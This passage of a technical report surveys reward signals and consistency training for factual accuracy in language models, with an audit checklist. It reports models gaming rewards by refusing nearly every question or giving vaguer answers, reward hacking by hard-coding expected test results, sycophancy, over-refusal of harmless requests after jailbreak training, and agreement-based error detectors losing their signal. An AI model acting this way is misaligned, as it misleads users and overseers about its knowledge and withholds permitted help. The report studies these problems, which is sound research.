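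These results are much better than those of an independent test. Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model with five factuality methods, including those of Lin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, and measured them all in the same way. Apart from a method that had learned to answer in one short sentence, only Chen and colleagues' method improved significantly on the untrained model, by 1.7 points on one combined score. For each method that still wrote at length, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained true but irrelevant claims.

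Amatya and colleagues trained only small adapters, and ran Chen and colleagues' method for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, so their results don't rule out larger gains from full training. They also tested the released FactAlign model, which its developers had trained in full. It made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported claims than its base model.

### Rewarding honest confidence and abstention

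When the correct answer is already known, no search is necessary. A simple reward for correct answers encourages guessing, so Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also have the model state its confidence $q$, from 0 to 1. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it and kept accuracy high.

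*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this works only because the penalty can't exceed 1. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer has a negative expected reward whenever $p$ is below about 65%. The model could then do better by giving an answer certain to be wrong with a stated confidence of zero, which earns zero.

RLCR can also train a model on self-consistent errors, which a plain reward for correctness cannot. If a model answers "horned helmets" in all eight samples, a plain reward gives every sample zero, so the model doesn't change. With RLCR, a sample that states a confidence of 0.9 gets −0.81 and one that states 0.6 gets −0.36, so the model learns to be less confident. If samples were scored against the majority answer instead of the known one, the same samples would get 0.99 and 0.84, and the model would learn to be more confident in the wrong answer.

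Other methods reward abstention directly. TruthRL (Wei et al., 2025) rewards a model for humility and for recognising the limits of its knowledge, according to *EvidenceRL* (2026). KnowRL (Ren et al., 2026) gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $3p-1$ points on average, so declining is better when $p$ is below two-thirds.

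With that reward, a model can learn to refuse nearly every question. In four of Amatya and colleagues' runs of KnowRL, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the time. A run with the paper's own settings avoided this. But KnowRL's released model refused 93% of 500 short factual questions, compared with 10% for its base model. It answered two questions correctly, down from the base model's nine. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that measure counts only the questions a model answers.

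### Combining agreement with outside labels

Checking only the answers on which the samples disagree takes fewer searches than checking every answer, but it misses the self-consistent errors. In the invented example of 1,000 questions, also checking a random tenth of the 660 unanimous answers would take 66 more searches and find about ten of the 100 self-consistent errors.

The random checks are more useful for detecting drift during training. With 66 checks, the estimated error rate of about 15% has a standard error of about 4 points, which is precise enough to detect a rise to 30% but not to 18%.

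A developer can also reward both outside support and agreement. If a supported claim earns 1 point and agreement adds up to $\lambda$ points, $\lambda$ should be less than 1. With $\lambda = 2$, a false claim that appears in every sample would earn 2 points, while a true one that appears in 40% of samples would earn 1.8. By recording the two terms separately, the developer can see whether agreement is rising while the share of supported claims falls.

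#### Choosing which answers to label

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, compared majority votes, known answers and mixtures of the two on the same mathematics problems. Their own method, CARE, uses known answers for 20% of the problems in each batch:

1. A small classifier estimates how likely the majority answer is to be right, using the spread of answers, their lengths and the model's hidden states.
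2. The problems with the most reliable majorities keep the majority-vote reward, with a weight equal to the estimated reliability.
3. A second classifier predicts how much a known answer would change the training signal for each of the other problems.
4. The problems with the largest predicted change get known answers. Training skips the rest.

The change in step 3 is the distance between the advantages that the two rewards produce. Suppose five of eight solutions share a wrong answer. The distance is 5.3 if two of the other three are right and 2.8 if none of them are, because a known answer helps most when there is a correct solution to reward. The distance is zero if all eight solutions share the wrong answer.

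The table gives the average accuracy of three Qwen3 models on six sets of problems.

| Reward | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Known answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Known answers for 20% chosen by entropy, votes for the rest | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
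| Known answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling 20% of the problems added almost nothing, whether they were chosen at random or by entropy. In both cases, training on the labelled problems alone worked better than also using votes for the rest, so the unfiltered votes made the results worse. Over two passes through about 17,000 problems, the accuracy of the majority answers declined and the models eventually collapsed. Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong votes mostly cancel out comes from much shorter runs.

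*TraPO* (2025) also uses labelled problems to decide which votes to trust, and reports that labelling 10% of the data gives results close to those of full supervision. *DecomposeRL* (2026) uses a similar mix of labelled and unlabelled data to train a model that verifies claims. For claims without a label, it drops the reward terms that need one and rewards verdicts that match the majority.

For factual questions, *FAITH* (2026) uses agreement and semantic entropy to estimate whether a model knows an answer, then bases rewards on both this estimate and correctness. Reinforcement learning with these rewards raised Llama 3 8B's precision by 1.5 points, compared with 0.7 for a reward based only on correctness. In a rerun by Amatya and colleagues, the gain was about a quarter of the published one, and the model never declined to answer. The biographies it wrote shrank from 274 words to 3, mainly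 because its first training stage had used very short answers.

No experiment from 2026 seems to compare training a model on facts using only agreement with training the same model using retrieved evidence. The most direct evidence is still the 2023 comparison by Tian and colleagues, which used models with only 7 billion parameters.

### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Cost | Coverage | Blind spot | How a model can game it |
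|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | About ten extra answers per question, more for long texts | Any question | Errors that every sample repeats | Give one fixed reply, or make vaguer claims |
| Consistency across related questions | Several extra questions per fact | Facts with checkable links to others | Myths whose details fit together | Decline everything, or change a true answer to fit a false one |
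| Retrieved evidence | A search and a verdict for every claim | Claims with written sources | True claims without a source, and myths that the sources repeat | Say less, or add true but irrelevant claims |
| Known answers | Labelling once, then almost free | Mostly short answers | Questions outside the labelled set | Guess whenever unsure |
| Known answers with a reward for declining | The same | The same | The same | Decline everything |
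| Known answers with stated confidence (RLCR) | The same | The same | The same | No known shortcut, because honest confidence earns the most |
| Agreement with labels for a small share | Extra answers, a classifier and some labels | Any question | Self-consistent errors without a label | Exploit the agreement reward wherever there is no label |

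## Checking what consistency training changed besides accuracy

Training can improve any of these signals without improving the model's answers, so a developer has to run the same tests before and after training, and measure more than accuracy.

### What to measure

Suppose consistency training leaves the invented model's 700 right and 300 wrong main answers unchanged, but makes the model repeat most of them in all ten samples. A detector flags every answer on which the samples disagree.

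| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Right answers with ten matching samples | 560 of 700 | 672 of 700 |
| Wrong answers with ten matching samples | 100 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Error rate among answers that pass the filter | 15% | 29% |
| The detector's AUROC | 0.73 | 0.53 |

For a detector that only flags or passes answers, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it flags. The detector flagged 67% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones before training, and 10% and 4% afterwards. A developer who tracked only accuracy and agreement would see that the model had become more consistent, but not that 170 errors the filter used to catch now pass it.

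Consistency training can also raise the share of correct claims by making answers shorter, because preference pairs often reward a model for making fewer claims. If an average answer goes from 12 correct and 4 wrong claims to 6 correct and 1 wrong, the share of correct claims rises from 75% to 86%, but readers get half as many correct facts. Counting correct and wrong claims separately shows this loss, and counting claims that give a specific name, date or number shows whether answers have become vaguer.

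To detect unnecessary abstention, a developer has to compare the model's answers to the same questions before and after training. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) test ways of reducing confident errors without retraining. They measure retention, the share of a model's confident right answers that stay right, and require it to be at least 97%. They also calculate a net gain, the number of errors removed minus the number of right answers lost. Suppose training changes 60 of the invented model's 300 wrong answers and 90 of its 700 right answers to "I don't know". The share of questions answered wrongly falls from 30% to 24%, but retention over all right answers is only 87% and the net gain is −30.

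A model's confidence can rise faster than its knowledge. Huang and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published a version from each stage of post-training. They asked each version 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if its average token probability was at least 95%. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
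|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, but confident right answers also increased. The last column is the better warning sign, because it rises only if confidence grows faster among wrong answers than among right ones. These results come from ordinary post-training, with no reward for agreement. Consistency training often uses the same algorithms, so the same measurement applies to it.

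### When the detector loses its signal

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often ten samples all fall into one group of similar answers on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. This happened on 1.0% of questions with the pretrained Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the post-trained version. Agreement scores are all tied on these questions, so their AUROC is exactly 0.5. The entropy of the next-token probabilities still reached an AUROC of 0.603 on them, which is weak but better than guessing.

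The loss of variety depends on the training recipe. In a series of models based on Mistral 7B, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group rose from zero to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. In Tülu 3 it was only 0.5%, although Huang and colleagues found a large rise in confident errors in the same model. The two studies used different questions and answer lengths, but their results suggest that a model can vary its answers and still be poorly calibrated.

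Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on pretrained models and 0.51 on post-trained ones. They resampled confident errors in this experiment, so 0.51 probably understates how well the method finds errors in general. Farquhar and colleagues' average AUROC of 0.79 also came from post-trained models, but those models were older and the average covered every kind of error.

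Raising the sampling temperature restores disagreement among samples but improves error detection only slightly. In Huang and colleagues' tests of a post-trained Mistral 7B, raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 reduced the share of confident errors that persisted across samples from 68% to 44%. The AUROC for detecting errors rose only from 0.535 to 0.548, presumably because correct answers also became less stable.

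Sorting errors by agreement between samples and then scoring them by agreement is partly circular. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) gives this warning about its own comparison, which reports AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96 for errors that change between samples and 0.34 to 0.55 for stable ones. Reporting the AUROC over all errors avoids the problem, as does testing the two groups with a signal that doesn't depend on agreement.

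A change in a model's settings can look like an effect of training. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) kept the models' weights fixed and switched their reasoning mode on or off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, and the models gave 43% to 65% as many different answers to open-ended questions as with reasoning off. If a developer tests a model without reasoning before training and with it afterwards, the model will seem to have lost variety even if training had no effect.

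### What happened to models with known faults

Consistency training can also change behaviour that has little to do with facts. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied this at the UK AI Security Institute. They fine-tuned open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 models, each with one of four faults:

- Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. For example, a model writes code that contains the expected test results instead of solving the problem.
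- Emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour learned from narrow data. Here, training on risky financial advice made models give harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- A spurious correlation, in which a model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions ambiance.
- Sycophancy, in which a model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training to these models. In five of them, the faulty model generates new answers and is fine-tuned on the result. Self-confidence keeps the most probable of three answers. Diverse decoding generates answers in three different ways and uses a separate ranking model to choose one. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it matches the model's answer in another format, such as step-by-step reasoning. Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft, and self-rewarding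 attaches the model's own score to its answer.

The other two use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same output for both. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains it to produce the same internal activations for both.

Across all seven methods, emergent misalignment fell in 115 of 160 runs (72%) and reward hacking in 111 of 175 (63%). The spurious correlation weakened in 86 of 173 runs (50%), as expected by chance. Sycophancy fell in 43 of 174 runs (25%), and that share ranged from 10% for ACT to 42% for diverse decoding.

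For models with up to 20 billion parameters, the table gives the average change in the rate of each fault, in percentage points. The first row is a control in which Africa and Mani trained each model on its own most probable answers, without scoring or selection.

| Training | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, no selection | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
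| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

Results varied widely between runs, often by more than the average effect. With diverse decoding, more runs showed a rise in sycophancy than a fall, but the average fell slightly.

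BCT and ACT had by far the largest effects, but they may also have damaged the models. The paper lists their average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as 26% and 28%. Guessing gives 25%, and the other five methods averaged about 52%. A model that can barely answer questions may also stop reward hacking. The paper's averages for each base model don't fit these figures, so the extent of any damage is uncertain.

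#### When picking the best sample makes a fault worse

Africa and Mani prove a condition for methods that draw $k$ samples and keep the one with the highest score. For a given prompt, let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ shows the fault:

$$\eta(s) = P(\text{fault} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the fault is at least as common in selected samples as in random ones, and drawing more samples cannot make it less common. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, both effects are reversed.

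Suppose half of all answers get a high score, and the fault appears in 40% of those and 20% of the rest. A random answer then has the fault 30% of the time. If we sample three answers and select the one with the highest score, at least one has a high score seven times in eight, so the selected answer has the fault in $0.875 \times 40\% + 0.125 \times 20\% = 37.5\%$ of cases. If the two fault rates were swapped, selection would lower the overall rate from 30% to 22.5%.

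The proposition also applies to factual errors, where the fault is a false answer and the score is agreement. Picking the most common answer, as in majority voting, makes an error more frequent if that answer is a myth, and less frequent if the wrong answers differ from one another.

#### How much comes from selection

In most of Africa and Mani's measurements, the fault rate differed by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers, so selection could explain little of what happened. On one model with the reward-hacking fault, self-rewarding worked best with a single sample, when there is nothing to select from, and had no effect with eight samples.

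The control, training without selection, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, at least as often as most of the consistency methods did. Africa and Mani conclude that much of the benefit comes from training a model on its own outputs, which shifts its general style of answering. Diverse decoding and BCT still reduced reward hacking significantly more than the control did.

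They attribute the increase in sycophancy to selection and refinement, since the control's average barely changed. This evidence is weaker, because sycophancy fell in only 30% of the control runs, and only multi-view consistency was significantly worse than the control in paired comparisons. Most of the methods also sampled at a higher temperature than the control, which may explain part of the difference.

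Africa and Mani compared the answers of an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts and found that they differed about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Sycophancy in this respect resembles self-consistent errors, and reward hacking resembles inconsistent ones, so consistency training would be expected to preserve sycophancy and self-consistent errors.

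#### Scale, earlier training and limits

Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points when Africa and Mani began consistency training from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, but hardly changed (−0.2 points) when they began from its post-trained version. The overall figures therefore probably overstate the risk for a developer who adds consistency training to a finished chatbot.

Model size also mattered. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. These runs covered only two models with one random seed each, so the reversal is tentative, but it is a reason not to test only a small version of a model.

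Consistency training also had side effects beyond the four faults. On StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, where 1 is the worst score. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

All four faults were artificial, and naturally occurring ones may respond differently. Language models judged many of the answers, and their mistakes may have affected the results. Africa and Mani also didn't test models that deliberately deceive, although they expect such behaviour to be stable, like sycophancy.

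### Why similar training can reduce sycophancy

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect on sycophancy in an earlier study, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They paired plain multiple-choice questions with versions in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. For BCT, they recorded the model's answer to the plain question and trained it to give the same answer to the other version. The paper also introduced ACT.

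The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy on MMLU without any suggestion.

| Model | Avoided the suggestion: before / BCT / ACT | MMLU: before / BCT / ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% / 62% / 64% | 61% / 62% / 59% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% / 80% / 82% | 77% / 79% / 78% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% / 74% / 73% | 66% / 66% / 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% / 80% / 80% | 81% / 82% / 83% |
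| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% / 89% / 87% | 90% / 89% / 88% |

Every model that Irpan and colleagues trained became less sycophantic, and most kept their accuracy. Training on the model's own answers helped preserve that accuracy. When they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, its MMLU score fell from 90% to 66%.

The two studies differ partly because of what varies between the answers they compare. Irpan and colleagues kept the question the same and varied the user's opinion, so any change in the answer was an inconsistency that training could remove. Methods that compare samples from a single prompt also keep the opinion the same. If the model agrees with the user in every sample, the samples are consistent, and training on them reinforces the agreement.

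The target answer matters as much. Training the model to keep its answer to the plain question fixes the error if that answer is right, but if it is wrong, the model learns to keep it even when a user corrects it. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume good behaviour on the plain prompt and could make a model consistently unsafe.

Africa and Mani attribute their result to the models already being sycophantic, so that the answers used as training targets were often sycophantic too. This explanation is convincing for the methods that train on the model's replies to users, but less clear for BCT and ACT, because a plain arithmetic question contains no opinion to agree with. The models' low MMLU scores suggest general damage, which could also explain part of the result.

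Irpan and colleagues also measured unnecessary refusals. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash with BCT to resist jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request. On one test, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests that look harmful, down from 89.5% to 77.9% on one set and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another. Such requests are rarer in ordinary use than in these sets. Some other training settings caused fewer refusals but gave weaker protection against jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help.

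### Empty answers and rigidity

Pres and colleagues concede that a model may avoid contradicting itself by saying very little, so they combine consistency with an ordinary training objective, which should reward helpful and specific answers. Alternatively, they propose adding consistency training at the end, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty only limits how far the model can move, so it must be strong enough, and the original model must have given useful answers.

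Pres and colleagues also concede that consistency can make a model rigid on tasks where the right answer depends on context. For example, a model trained to ignore a user's background when answering factual questions might also ignore it when the user asks for an explanation suited to a child. Irpan and colleagues similarly worry that models may learn to ignore too much of a prompt. Pres and colleagues propose no specific remedy, but they argue that some loss of accuracy may be worthwhile if a model becomes easier to audit.

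Pres and colleagues warn in their appendix that if people judge consistency from a model's explanations, training on those judgments could reward convincing explanations over honest ones, because people tend to accept plausible explanations. They therefore recommend using human feedback sparingly and continuing to test for deception.

### A short audit

1. Set aside questions with known answers before training. Include ordinary facts, popular misconceptions, prompts that call for long answers, and questions on which a user suggests a right or a wrong answer. Add some requests that the model should refuse and some harmless ones that look similar.
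2. Fix the prompts, temperature, number of samples, length limit, reasoning mode and rule for matching answers. Use the same settings in every test.
3. Test the original model. Record its accuracy, its abstentions, and its correct, wrong and specific claims per answer. Record its confidence and the agreement among its samples separately for right and wrong answers, and calculate the detector's AUROC with refusals left out.
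4. Set limits in advance, such as retention of at least 97% and no rise in the share of confident answers that are wrong.
5. Train the model with several random seeds, at the size intended for release. Train a control on the same number of the model's own answers, without selection, to find out what the consistency signal adds.
6. Repeat the tests and compare them question by question. Count right answers that turned into abstentions or errors, and wrong answers that became the same in every sample.
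7. Choose a new threshold for the detector on a separate set of labelled questions. If its AUROC has fallen, try scoring the new model's answers against samples from the original model, and keep that detector only if it works on the same tests.
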